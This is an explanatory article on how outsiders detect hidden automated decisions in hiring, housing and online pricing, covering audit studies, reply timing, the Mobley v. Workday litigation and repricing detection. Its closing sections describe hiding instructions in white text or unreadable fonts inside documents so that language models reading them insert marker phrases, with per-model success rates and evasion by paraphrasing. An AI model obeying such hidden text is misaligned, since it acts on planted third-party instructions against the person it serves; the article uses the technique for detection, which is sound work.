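# Detecting Hidden Automated Decisions from Outside: Field Audits, Their Power and Their Legal Limits

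## Hidden automated decisions and the field tests used to study them

An automated decision is one that software makes, either alone or with human review that rarely changes the result. Employers use automated decisions to sort job applications, lenders to approve loans, landlords to choose tenants, online sellers to set prices, and social media platforms to rank posts. The people affected often don't know that a decision was automated. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held focus groups on the subject, and its *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI and automation.

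Asking the employer may not settle the matter. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a report from March 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily described their hiring to the regulator. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and because the employers did not see it that way, their privacy notices did not tell candidates. (Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the worst of the lot, either.)

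Outsiders can also run a field audit, which is an experiment on a real decision-maker who does not know about the test. An auditor might send an employer two applications that differ in one respect and compare the replies. Social scientists developed the method to detect racial discrimination by landlords and employers, decades before anyone applied it to software.

### Two questions about one rejection

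Someone looking at a rejection from outside may want to know whether software made the decision, or which inputs affected it, such as the applicant's degree, postcode or name. The two questions matter for different legal reasons. In the UK, an applicant can contest a decision and ask for a person to review it if no real person took part in making it. Under discrimination law, it is mostly the inputs that matter. A US landlord who refuses a tenant for being Black breaks fair housing law whether the refusal comes from an agent or a program.

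Whether software made a decision also depends partly on what counts as a decision. For example, an online application for a forklift driving job may begin by asking whether the applicant holds a licence, and immediately reject anyone who answers no. This is a knock-out rule, a fixed condition for rejecting an application without scoring it. Recruiters also call it a "kill question". In *Key findings*, the ICO takes the view that the result is not legally a "decision", because the system enforces a static rule and does not evaluate the candidate. That view concerns data protection law, but for an outsider trying to work out what happened, the rejection is still an automated decision because software turned the applicant away.

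Suppose the applicant does have a licence. A screening tool (software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, whether or not a person decides afterwards) gives the application a score, which sets its place in the recruiter's queue. If the recruiter reads from the top and stops after finding enough people to interview, the application in 200th place fails without anyone having rejected it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, but the green candidates in the same round got a real review. Whether an employer "uses automated decisions" can therefore depend on the applicant's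 score.

A hidden automated decision can also occur when a tool makes a recommendation and a person nearly always accepts it. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters, most of whom felt firmly in charge of their decisions. One said she moved the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved on to interviews "almost blindly". She still felt in control because the bot only did what she told it to do. Interviews like these show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, since the researchers messaged 560 people to find 19 of their participants.

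At the far end, the forklift driver's score falls below a threshold and the system sends a rejection before any recruiter opens the file. Estimates of how often this happens are poor. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 figure from the website Resume Builder that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Both figures appear to rest on what firms say about their own automation, and the ICO found that firms get this wrong.

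Real hiring mixes these arrangements. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, receive a slate of AI-recommended candidates, which they may check or skip, and can add others by searching manually. Two vacancies on the same site can therefore go through different processes. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed also used generative AI to write job descriptions, scoring guides and interview summaries. Software used this way shapes what the human sees without choosing anyone, and is hard to place on the range.

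### Why outcomes cannot show who decided

A clerk could do the software's job by following a card of instructions: reject anyone without a licence, reject anyone with under two years' experience, and pass the rest. Every applicant would get the same answer from the clerk as from the program. Formally, the rule is a function *f* that turns an application *x* into an outcome *f*(*x*). An auditor who submits applications and records the outcomes learns values of *f*, and with enough applications can map the rule quite well. But these values don't show whether a person or a program applied the rule, and ten thousand more applications would only provide more data of the same kind.

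People who work with software can end up making nearly the same choices as it does. Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people in the US online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates, usually with recommendations from a simulated AI. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance that a participant would choose a mostly White shortlist was 49% without recommendations. When the simulated AI was moderately biased, favouring White candidates about 74% of the time, that chance rose to 75%. An outsider who saw only those rates would struggle to tell whether people or the software had made the choices.

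This result is limited because the participants came from an online panel, not recruiting firms, and matching averages do not prove that each person copied each recommendation. When the bias was most extreme and the tool recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, participants deviated slightly from its recommendations, choosing mostly White shortlists about 90% of the time.

Evidence that software made a decision has to come from something other than the pattern of acceptances and rejections, such as the timing of replies or the reaction to material that a person would never notice. To learn which inputs affected the decision, testers can change one thing, hold the rest constant, and see whether the outcome changes. If changing the name on an application reliably changes the reply, then the name mattered, whether a clerk or a program read it. This is why a method from the era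 of rental offices and posted letters also works for software.

### From paired testers to written applications

Employers and landlords tend to give the socially acceptable answer when asked how they treat people. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) gives this as the main reason for running audits instead of asking them.

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method's activist roots to the 1940s and 1950s, when US civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that was still legal. By the 1960s, fair housing groups were using paired testing, in which two people matched on everything relevant except one trait are sent to the same decision-maker. In Britain, the research institute Political and Economic Planning tested employers in 1967, choosing firms that migrants had accused of discrimination.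 According to *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market* (Heath, 2019), 15 of the 40 white testers got a positive response, compared with 10 of the 40 Hungarian testers and 1 of the 40 West Indian or Asian testers. Heath credits the study with helping to persuade the government to pass the Race Relations Act of 1968.

The US housing audits came ten years after the British test, though they are often credited with starting this kind of testing, and were far larger. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reported the results for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In May and June 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers visited rental and sales agents in 40 metropolitan areas, completing 3,264 paired audits. The testers in each pair were the same sex and similar in age, appearance,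 stated income and family size. They asked for identical housing, filled in their report forms separately, and could not compare notes until the audits in their area had finished.

On an overall index of housing availability, rental agents favoured the white tester in 48% of audits and the Black tester in 21%, with no difference in the remaining 31%. Wienk and colleagues measured discrimination as the gap between the first two figures, which was 27 percentage points for rental agents and 15 for sales agents. The subtraction accounts for chance differences, such as an agent letting the last flat between the two visits. Chance can favour either tester, so the audits that favoured the Black tester give a rough idea of how many of those favouring the white tester were also due to chance. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) acknowledges that the net figure can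 understate discrimination. For instance, agents who deliberately favour Black applicants would cancel out others who deliberately favour white applicants.

Wienk and colleagues also calculated that if 27% of agents discriminate, a Black renter who visits four agents has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.73⁴) of meeting at least one who does. This treats the 27%, which is a net difference, as the share of agents who discriminate, which isn't quite accurate.

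The 21% also bears on the two mistakes that any audit can make. A false positive is a wrong conclusion that an agent discriminated or that software made a decision. A false negative is a failure to detect discrimination or an automated decision that did occur. If luck alone often puts one tester ahead, a single pair in which the white tester did better is weak evidence against that agent, and treating it as proof risks a false positive. Equal treatment in a single pair doesn't rule out discrimination by the agent either.

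A more basic problem with live testers is that researchers cannot randomly assign race to a person, so two testers always differ in ways that the researcher has not matched and may not have noticed. Testers also usually know what the study is for. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman called the matching of testers the "Achilles heel" of the method. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, think that critics overstate this problem, and point out that the British researchers had used professional actors, whose job is to play a part consistently.

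In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the first correspondence test, a field audit that uses written applications from invented people. They sent British employers matched applications instead of sending people. *Correspondence Tests*, an encyclopedia entry, lists some of the names they used, including John Robinson, Errol Gardiner and Santokh Singh. The researchers rotated the letter styles equally between the groups so that no group benefited from a better letter.

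Later researchers used random assignment, which means letting chance decide which treatment each subject gets. For example, a coin toss can decide which of two names goes on a résumé. Over many tosses, the stronger résumé appears under each name about equally often, so a lasting gap in replies must come from either the name or chance. Statistics can estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap that large. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four résumés to each employer. Résumés with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

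Tests that use letters don't cover the hiring process after the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 audits of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, even though substantial further discrimination happened after the callback. This limitation matters somewhat less for studying software, since the employers who spoke to the ICO mostly automated the early stages, before candidates had direct contact with a person.

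### The 2014 proposal to audit algorithms

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using audit studies to test internet platforms. Their opening example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents across the US used. American's staff adjusted the order of search results to favour the company's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". Travel agents and competitors noticed because the top result was often a longer and more expensive American flight. No one would notice subtler bias just by looking at pages that differ for every user. Detecting it takes systematic testing, and the paper outlines five designs.

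In a code audit, the researcher reads the program's code. Companies guard their code, though, and publishing it would help spammers and cheats. Even with the code, a researcher may not be able to tell what the program does. Part of the ranking code of the discussion site Reddit was public, and expert programmers still disagreed openly about what it did. A program's behaviour also depends on its input data, and discrimination is unlikely to appear in the code as an explicit instruction.

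A noninvasive user audit collects what ordinary users saw, either by asking them or by having them share their searches and results. It shows what happens to real people, but the researcher changes nothing, so if poorer users get worse results, many causes could explain it. Users' memories are also unreliable, and people are reluctant to share information about their health or money.

In a scraping audit, a script sends a platform repeated requests and stores the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to find that Netflix had sorted its films into 76,897 micro-genres. Scraping can collect more public output than a person could read, but without random assignment it too provides little evidence about causes.

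The sock puppet audit closely resembles the correspondence test. A sock puppet is an invented user account, often run by a program. The researcher can give two accounts identical histories, vary one trait, and compare how the platform treats them. This can show whether the trait caused a difference in treatment, even for traits that volunteers would hesitate to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. The method also requires giving the platform false information, which Sandvig and colleagues feared would break US computer-misuse law.

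Their preferred design, the crowdsourced audit, replaces the sock-puppet programs with many paid or volunteer people who carry out set tasks and send back what they see. An outsider learns much the same from either design. They preferred crowdsourcing largely for legal reasons, because they thought a real person using a website was unlikely to break rules against bots.

Any design that involves pretence also raises ethical problems. The target cannot consent to a test it must not know about, and Sandvig and colleagues say that audits waste innocent people's time. Researchers have accepted these problems when the question is important enough. But in 2001, a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants a made-up complaint of food poisoning. The dean called it an egregious error of judgment, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

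None of the five designs is meant to test whether software made the decision. Sandvig and colleagues could take that for granted because they were studying systems like Google's search engine, where software clearly picks the results. With an employer or a landlord, it is often unclear whether software decided. Even a code audit shows only what a program would do, not whether the firm acted on its output or which settings it used. Vecchione and colleagues give an example of how much settings matter. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used a 99% confidence threshold. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80%.

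### One platform or a whole market

The older housing audits measured how common discrimination was among landlords and agents in general, so no single landlord mattered much to the result. An algorithm audit of the kind proposed in 2014 usually targets one named company. Each platform has its own interface, so the auditor has to build new tools for each. Some markets also have only one firm worth testing. Google's share of searches, for example, was as high as 98% in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues compare this kind of work to investigative journalism or a prosecution, so they expect companies to fight back.

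Measuring a market and judging a single company require different samples. For a market, an auditor needs a representative set of decision-makers and can test each of them once or twice. The British test of 1967 covered only firms that someone had already accused, so Heath had to leave it out of his comparison of studies over time. For a single company, the auditor needs many tests of that company, and the results don't show how its competitors behave. Shared software makes the distinction a little less clear, because one supplier's tool can screen applicants for many employers. The supplier can also become the target itself. eWeek's *Stanford Study* mentions one example, the lawsuit Mobley v. Workday, which concerns claims that Workday's software unfairly screened out candidates.

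Mistakes are also more serious when an audit names a firm, because a false positive is then a false accusation. One wrong call about a pair of visits has little effect on the average in a market study. Donna Shalala, then an assistant secretary at HUD, warned in the foreword to Wienk and colleagues' national study against ranking cities by their scores, because in one area with an estimate of 30%, the true level of discrimination could have been anywhere from 3% to 57%. Most areas had between 30 and 50 paired visits of each type. If that many pairs leave so wide a range for a whole metropolitan area, one or two provide very little evidence about a single landlord.

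## Timing, consistency and sudden change as signs of a machine

An applicant who gets a rejection at two in the morning may reasonably suspect that no one read the application. How strong that evidence is depends on how often rejections also arrive at that hour when a person has made the decision. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | software decided) ÷ P(sign | a person decided)

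The likelihood ratio divides the probability of seeing the sign if software made the decision by the probability of seeing it if a person did. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the sign is not evidence either way, however machine-like it looks. To estimate the odds that software made the decision, an auditor multiplies the ratio by the initial odds that software decides rejections of this kind.

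Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor believes software decides one rejection in five, which is odds of 1:4. Software sends its rejections evenly around the clock, so about 20% arrive between midnight and 5 a.m. Recruiters rarely work at night, and only 0.5% of their rejections arrive then. A rejection from software is therefore 40 times as likely to arrive in those hours as one from a recruiter (20 ÷ 0.5). A night-time rejection raises the odds that software made the decision from 1:4 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

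Some recruiters may decide during the day and leave the system to send the emails overnight. If this happens with 2% of human rejections, the share of human rejections arriving at night rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, the ratio drops to 8 and the probability falls to 67%. If it happens with 20% of them, the ratio falls slightly below 1 and the probability returns to about the original one in five. The conclusion therefore depends on how often recruiters delay their emails, which an outsider usually has to guess.

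The starting odds are also a guess. With a starting estimate that one rejection in 50 is automated, the same ratio of 40 would give a probability of only 45%. Surveys on automated rejection are little help because they count firms rather than rejections.

Knock-out rules cause a different problem because they are software. Suppose the auditor treats a rejection within an hour as a sign that a screening tool scored the applicant. The numbers are again invented.

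| How the rejection came about | Rejections | Of these, within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person read the application | 80 | 0.8 (1%) |
| A knock-out rule rejected it | 15 | 13.5 (90%) |
| A tool scored it and rejected it | 5 | 4.5 (90%) |

Software produced 18 of the 18.8 fast rejections, or 96%, so a fast rejection is excellent evidence that some kind of software turned the applicant away. But a scoring tool produced only 4.5 of them, or 24%. An auditor who forgot about knock-out rules would compare the 4.5 only with the 0.8 that software didn't produce, and put the scoring tool's share at 85%. Test applications that meet every stated requirement make this mistake less likely, although employers can have unstated requirements.

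### Reply speed and the hour of the reply

The time of day a reply arrives and how quickly it arrives are separate signs. Scheduled emails can explain why a rejection arrives at night, but not why it arrives an hour after the application, because someone or something must already have made the decision. A recruiter in another time zone could explain both. So could an already-filled vacancy, if the system sends a standard rejection to everyone who applies afterwards.

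Auditors can look for signs of automation by choosing when to apply. A recruiter at a desk might easily answer an 11 a.m. application by noon, but probably not a 1 a.m. application by 2 a.m. If an auditor spreads applications over the whole week, people should take longer to reply over nights and weekends, while software that acts on arrival should take about as long at any hour. But a reply after three working days doesn't show that anyone read the application, because an employer can build a delay into its automated rejections.

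This kind of evidence reached a US court in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday supplies software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company for discrimination in February 2023. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him file an amended one, which added detail about his applications and rejections. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and had been rejected every time. For one of them, a customer service job at the insurer Unum, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

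Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued that July. Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants, and she found that the night-time emails supported a "plausible inference that the decision was automated". She also relied on the timing, together with the number of rejections and Mobley's allegations about biased training data, to find it plausible that Workday's algorithms had caused the rejections. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others whether or not anyone intends it.

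At this stage of a US lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible. The order repeats the Supreme Court's standard that plausibility requires more than a sheer possibility but is not a "probability requirement". The judge therefore did not need to ask how often a recruiter's rejection arrives at 1:50 a.m., the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

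See and Tyman (2024), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, point out that the fast rejection in *Mobley v. Workday* may only show Workday's system applying an employer's minimum qualifications as a knock-out test. This would also matter legally. The court said that if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable as an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The 1:50 a.m. email is therefore good evidence that software rejected Mobley, but much weaker evidence that Workday's artificial intelligence (AI) did.

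Mobley also had many rejections to choose from. At the invented 0.5% rate from above, someone rejected 100 times, always by people, would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one rejection overnight. One overnight email out of 100 is therefore weak evidence. The court cited three rejections at such hours, and the chance of three or more is only about 1.4%. But this calculation treats the emails as independent. If several of the employers used the same overnight schedule, that could explain all three.

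In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Four people had already joined him, and each reported at least one "automated" rejection email for a job whose requirements they said they met. Workday replied that the five had not met the minimum qualifications for every job and had received some interviews or offers. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge left those differences for later but limited the group to people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, excluding anyone screened only on criteria that the employer had chosen. An applicant can't tell from the time on a rejection email which kind of screening they went through.

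Timing can also miss the kind of influence at issue in the case. Workday has consistently denied that its AI decides who gets hired. In ITPro's article *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court said that a "low" result might be enough to put someone in the group, even if the AI cannot reject anyone by itself. If a recruiter sees "low" and clicks "reject" during office hours, the timing of the rejection email won't reveal the AI's influence.

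### Workday's comparison of employers

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November 2026, in which Workday asked the court to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a wider class action. One of Workday's arguments is in effect a likelihood ratio. The company says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If a sign is just as common without the software as with it, it doesn't help show whether the software was used.

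These are one party's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. "The same outcomes" is also a crude comparison. Most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so both would occur among employers with and without the features even if the features had a large effect. A proper test would compare rejection rates, and possibly reply times, with the features on and off for similar applicants and jobs. Employers without the features might also have used knock-out rules or another supplier's tool.

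The argument does weaken one inference, though. In 2024 the judge gave weight to Workday being the common denominator in Mobley's rejections. If Workday's figures are right, about four in five of the employers in the declarations had none of the challenged features switched on. Those employers shared a system for receiving applications. Applicants could not have known this when they applied, because only Workday and its customers can see the settings.

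In July 2025 the judge also added applicants screened by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired. Bussing, a lawyer, concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a March 2026 order on part of the case changed little. In June 2026 Workday failed to escape claims under California law (Wiessner, 2026, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*). None of these rulings settled whether software made any particular decision. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the request to break up the group was still pending on 25 November 2026, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027.

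### Identical answers to identical applications

A program with fixed rules gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. People are less consistent, since a recruiter may be tired or may have just read a much better application. An auditor can exploit this difference with a repeat-submission test. The auditor sends one employer several copies of an application under different names, varying the layout slightly so that nobody notices the duplication, and counts how often the answers agree.

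If a recruiter would accept an application with probability *p* and judges each copy independently, the chance that all *n* answers agree is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a borderline application with *p* = 0.5, five answers agree about 6% of the time. A fully consistent program would always give the same answer, so five matching answers give a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of a program. For a weak application that the recruiter accepts only 5% of the time, five answers agree 77% of the time and the ratio falls to 1.3.

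The test therefore needs a borderline application, which is hard to find. The auditor can't identify one by testing the target, because a consistent program gives the same answer every time, even in borderline cases. The best available guide is how similar employers respond. If they accept the application about half the time and the target rejects it five times out of five, that is some evidence that the target uses a program, although it may just have higher standards.

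People can easily give answers consistent enough to look like a machine's in this test. The clerk with the card of instructions would do so, as would a recruiter who always follows a tool's score, or one who recognises the second copy and repeats the first answer.

Mixed answers are weak evidence that a person decided, because software can also be inconsistent. A tool that ranks applicants against each other may put the same application 10th on Monday and 200th on Friday because stronger candidates have arrived. Some tools built on large language models give varying answers to the same text. Testers can limit the effect of new applicants by sending a control pair (two identical tests that measure how much results differ by chance) at the same time, but this does not stop a language model's answers from varying.

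The wording of a rejection is weak evidence of automation, because recruiters also use templates. A factually wrong reason is more useful. IBTimes UK's *Workday Hit With Lawsuit* (2025) describes an applicant who said that many of her rejections arrived outside business hours, and that some wrongly told her that she lacked the minimum qualifications. Software misreading her CV could explain the error, but so could a recruiter picking the wrong reason from a menu. The evidence for software would be stronger if the same error recurred each time she submitted the same details and stopped when she rephrased them.

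### Prices that follow a rival's price

Online prices give an outsider far more data than job applications do, because a seller may change a price hundreds of times in public. Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), used these changes to look for sellers who set prices with software. They recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes in two periods, from September to December 2014 and from August to September 2015.

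They chose that interval after a trial in which they checked five products once a minute for three days. In the trial, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Amazon's platform, rather than the sellers, produced this apparent sign of automation. Its servers could take up to 15 minutes to synchronize a new price, so a page sometimes briefly showed the old price again after a change. The researchers opened a seller account, changed some prices of their own and found that customers could not buy at the outdated price.

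Their test assumes that pricing software bases a seller's price partly on other sellers' prices. For every product, the researchers tracked three target prices: the lowest price, the second lowest, and Amazon's own price if it sold the product. They excluded the seller being tested from the targets so that a seller with the lowest price would not be compared with itself. They then compared each seller's price history with each target using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which replaces each price with its rank in its own series and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree. A seller who always stays exactly one dollar above the lowest rival scores 1, and a seller whose prices have no relation to the target scores about 0.

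Chen and colleagues flagged a seller if ρ was at least 0.7, the p-value was at most 0.05, and the seller had changed the product's price at least 20 times. (The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two series were unrelated.) These criteria flagged 543 sellers, 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed a price at least 20 times. Of these, 426 tracked the lowest price, 425 the second lowest and 176 Amazon's. The groups overlap heavily, partly because a seller who follows the lowest price will often seem to follow the second lowest too.

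The number of sellers flagged depends heavily on how many price changes the method requires. It flags 543 sellers when it requires 20 changes and 918 when it requires 10. The researchers chose 20 as a conservative value near the point where the curve of flagged sellers levels off. They could not check this choice against known cases because they had no ground truth (records or admissions showing how a decision was really made). It is therefore unknown how many of the extra 375 sellers used software, or how many of the 543 did not.

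The p-value is weaker evidence here than it seems, because the usual calculation treats each observation as independent, and a price recorded at noon is normally the same at 12:25. Thousands of readings may contain only a few dozen price changes, so unrelated series can easily pass the 0.05 test. The requirement of 20 changes is a better protection. Shared causes remain a problem, since sellers who buy from the same wholesaler may raise prices in the same week without tracking each other's prices, and the first period included the pre-Christmas sales.

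The method also doesn't show who is copying whom. If a program copies the prices of a shopkeeper who sets them by hand, their price histories match, and the method can flag both. Comparing each seller's prices with the other's slightly later prices would help show who moved first, if the readings were frequent enough. A better test would be an experiment in which an auditor with a seller account, like the one the researchers used for their check, changes a price at randomly chosen moments and records which rivals follow. Random timing rules out shared costs as an explanation, and it would be hard to explain a rival who followed dozens of times, as readily at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., as a person setting prices by hand.

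Matching a rival's prices by hand day and night would be hard but not impossible, since a large seller could employ people in shifts. Amazon also offered a tool that let a seller match the lowest price once with a click, so a diligent person could follow a rival quite closely for a while. Doing so for hundreds of products over months would be much harder. The likelihood ratio in favor of a machine grows with the number of products and nights, as long as each reaction adds new evidence.

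### What repricing software can do

*Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, using the suppliers' own descriptions. Some cost only a few dozen euros a month, and the tools typically promise to reprice hundreds or thousands of products within minutes. Because automation is so cheap and widespread, the starting odds that a busy online seller uses software are higher, and even a modest sign can make it likely. Calzolari and Hanspach cite the Amazon study for an estimate that repricing software set roughly 30% of prices on the US marketplace in 2015, and they expect the share to have risen considerably since.

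The catalogue also suggests which software the correlation test would miss. Fixed-rule tools follow the seller's instructions, and one lets a seller stay five euros above the cheapest competitor as long as the profit margin allows it. A rule like this produces the kind of correlation that Chen and colleagues looked for. Other tools undercut rivals step by step and then jump back to a high price, a pattern that follows a rule but may not correlate well with any target price. Self-learning tools adjust to what has happened before and may try out prices to see how customers react. They can therefore respond differently to the same rival price on different days, which an outside observer could mistake for a person changing their mind.

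A machine-like pattern does not show that the machine is sophisticated. Calzolari and Hanspach discuss a study of the Dutch marketplace Bol.com by Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting and one of pharmaceutical prices by Brown and MacKay. Both found that simple rules can generate the patterns people associate with algorithmic pricing. Calzolari and Hanspach also left out software that only suggests a price for a person to approve. A seller who approves every suggestion within minutes would look the same from outside as one whose software needs no approval.

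### An abrupt break in behaviour

Comparing a firm with its own past avoids some of these problems. If a petrol station changes its prices about four times a day for a year and then about eleven times a day from the first of July, something happened around that date. Statisticians call this a structural break, and there is a standard way to look for one. For each possible date *t*, the auditor compares a single average for the whole period with separate averages before and after *t*:

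F(*t*) = (S₀ − S(*t*)) ÷ (S(*t*) ÷ (*n* − 2))

S₀ is the sum of squared differences between each day's figure and the single average. S(*t*) is the same sum using the two separate averages, and *n* is the number of days. A large F means two averages fit much better than one, and the date with the largest F is the best candidate for the break.

Testing every date and keeping the best one makes a chance break more likely, so the test needs a higher threshold. For one date fixed in advance, the usual 5% threshold for F is about 3.8 in a long series. If the auditor searches the middle 70% of the period, it rises to between 8 and 9. Both figures assume that the daily numbers are independent, and prices that drift from one day to the next can produce a convincing break where there is none. An auditor who learns from a supplier's announcement when a firm installed the software can test that date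 alone, and a break there is stronger evidence than one found by searching.

In a 2020 study of how algorithms affect competition, Assad and colleagues used structural breaks in the behaviour of German petrol stations to infer when the stations adopted pricing software. Calzolari and Hanspach note that research of this kind identifies the use of algorithms without any information about what those algorithms are like. They also say that such studies find effects on profit margins that vary with market structure.

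A few wrong labels matter less in a market-wide study like that one than in a case against a single station. A new owner, a rival opening across the road or a chain moving its pricing to head office could each cause a sharp change while people still set every price. Requiring several measures to change sharply at the same time, such as the number of price changes and the delay before responding to a rival, helps, although a keen new manager might change both.

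The same approach could work on an employer. If its typical time to reject an applicant fell from six days to forty minutes within a week, screening software would be an obvious possible explanation, as would a new knock-out question. An auditor would need to have been sending applications for months before the change, because one who started afterwards would see only fast rejections.

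## Test material that only a machine will read

An auditor can only observe reply times and price histories, but can build a test into the application by adding a probe, a feature that machines and people should react to differently. The clearest kind is text that software reads and a person never sees.

An auditor can hide a sentence in a PDF by making it the same colour as the background. A person looking at the page won't see it, but software usually extracts the stored text, whatever its colour. If the reply reflects the hidden sentence, software has almost certainly read the document.

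If the decision-maker replies with written comments, the auditor can use the hidden text to request a harmless marker, such as an unusual phrase that a person would be very unlikely to write by chance. But most employers and landlords send only a yes or a no, or nothing at all. The auditor then needs a selection probe, which changes the applicant's chance of success, and has to distinguish that change from the effects of all the other reasons for accepting or rejecting someone.

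A selection probe gives far weaker evidence per application than a randomly chosen marker. Suppose hidden text raises the chance of a callback from 10% to 15% if software reads it. One callback has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of software. If the auditor instead picks a marker at random from 1,200 possibilities, suppose software reproduces it 80% of the time. A person who happens to write one of the 1,200 has a 1 in 1,200 chance of picking the right one, so a match has a likelihood ratio of at least 960.

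### Markers in peer reviews

The best-developed markers come from academic peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. Some reviewers now give the paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes. To catch them, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, hid an instruction in each paper asking for a marker in the review. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.)

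They tried three kinds of marker: an invented citation made of a surname and a year, an ordinary-sounding opening phrase assembled from short word lists, and a rare technical term in quotation marks. For each paper, they drew a marker at random from 109,989 possible citations, 1,200 openings or 1,000 terms. They asked four models of the time to review papers submitted to a machine learning conference, usually 100 papers for each combination of model and marker.

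When the instruction was in white text on the last page, the citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. The technical term appeared in 82% to 95% of reviews from three of the models, but only 45% of those from OpenAI's o1-mini. The results also depended on how the instruction was hidden. When the researchers used a symbol font that people cannot read, OpenAI's GPT-4o included the markers in at least 87% of reviews and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in at most 3%.

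A reviewer who suspects a trap might ask a second chatbot to paraphrase the review. The paraphrases kept the citation at least 94% of the time but never kept the opening phrase. A reviewer might also cut off the last page, so the researchers put the instruction on page 11 of longer papers, and GPT-4o produced the citation in only 46% of those reviews.

A marker shows that a model read the document and wrote at least part of the reply, but not that the model made the judgment. A reviewer may decide to reject a paper and then have a chatbot write up the reasons, and a recruiter could do the same with a rejection letter.

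### Limiting false accusations across thousands of reviews

A conference that checks 10,000 reviews with a test that wrongly flags one in a thousand would accuse about ten innocent reviewers. Rao and colleagues therefore control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false accusation across all the tests.

Their guarantee comes from drawing the markers at random. Suppose a person writes a review without seeing the hidden text, and the review happens to contain *v* of the *W* possible markers. Because the organisers drew that paper's marker independently of anything the reviewer wrote, the chance that it is among those *v* is *v* ÷ *W*. This is true however the person writes, even if their natural style resembles a chatbot's. The probability of at least one false flag cannot be more than the sum of the chances for each of the *n* reviews:

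family-wise error rate ≤ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) ÷ *W*

The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to control this rate, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. With 10,000 reviews and a 5% limit, each review may have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of a false match. Even a review with just one of the 109,989 citations has about a 1 in 110,000 chance, which is above that maximum, so the conference could never flag anyone.

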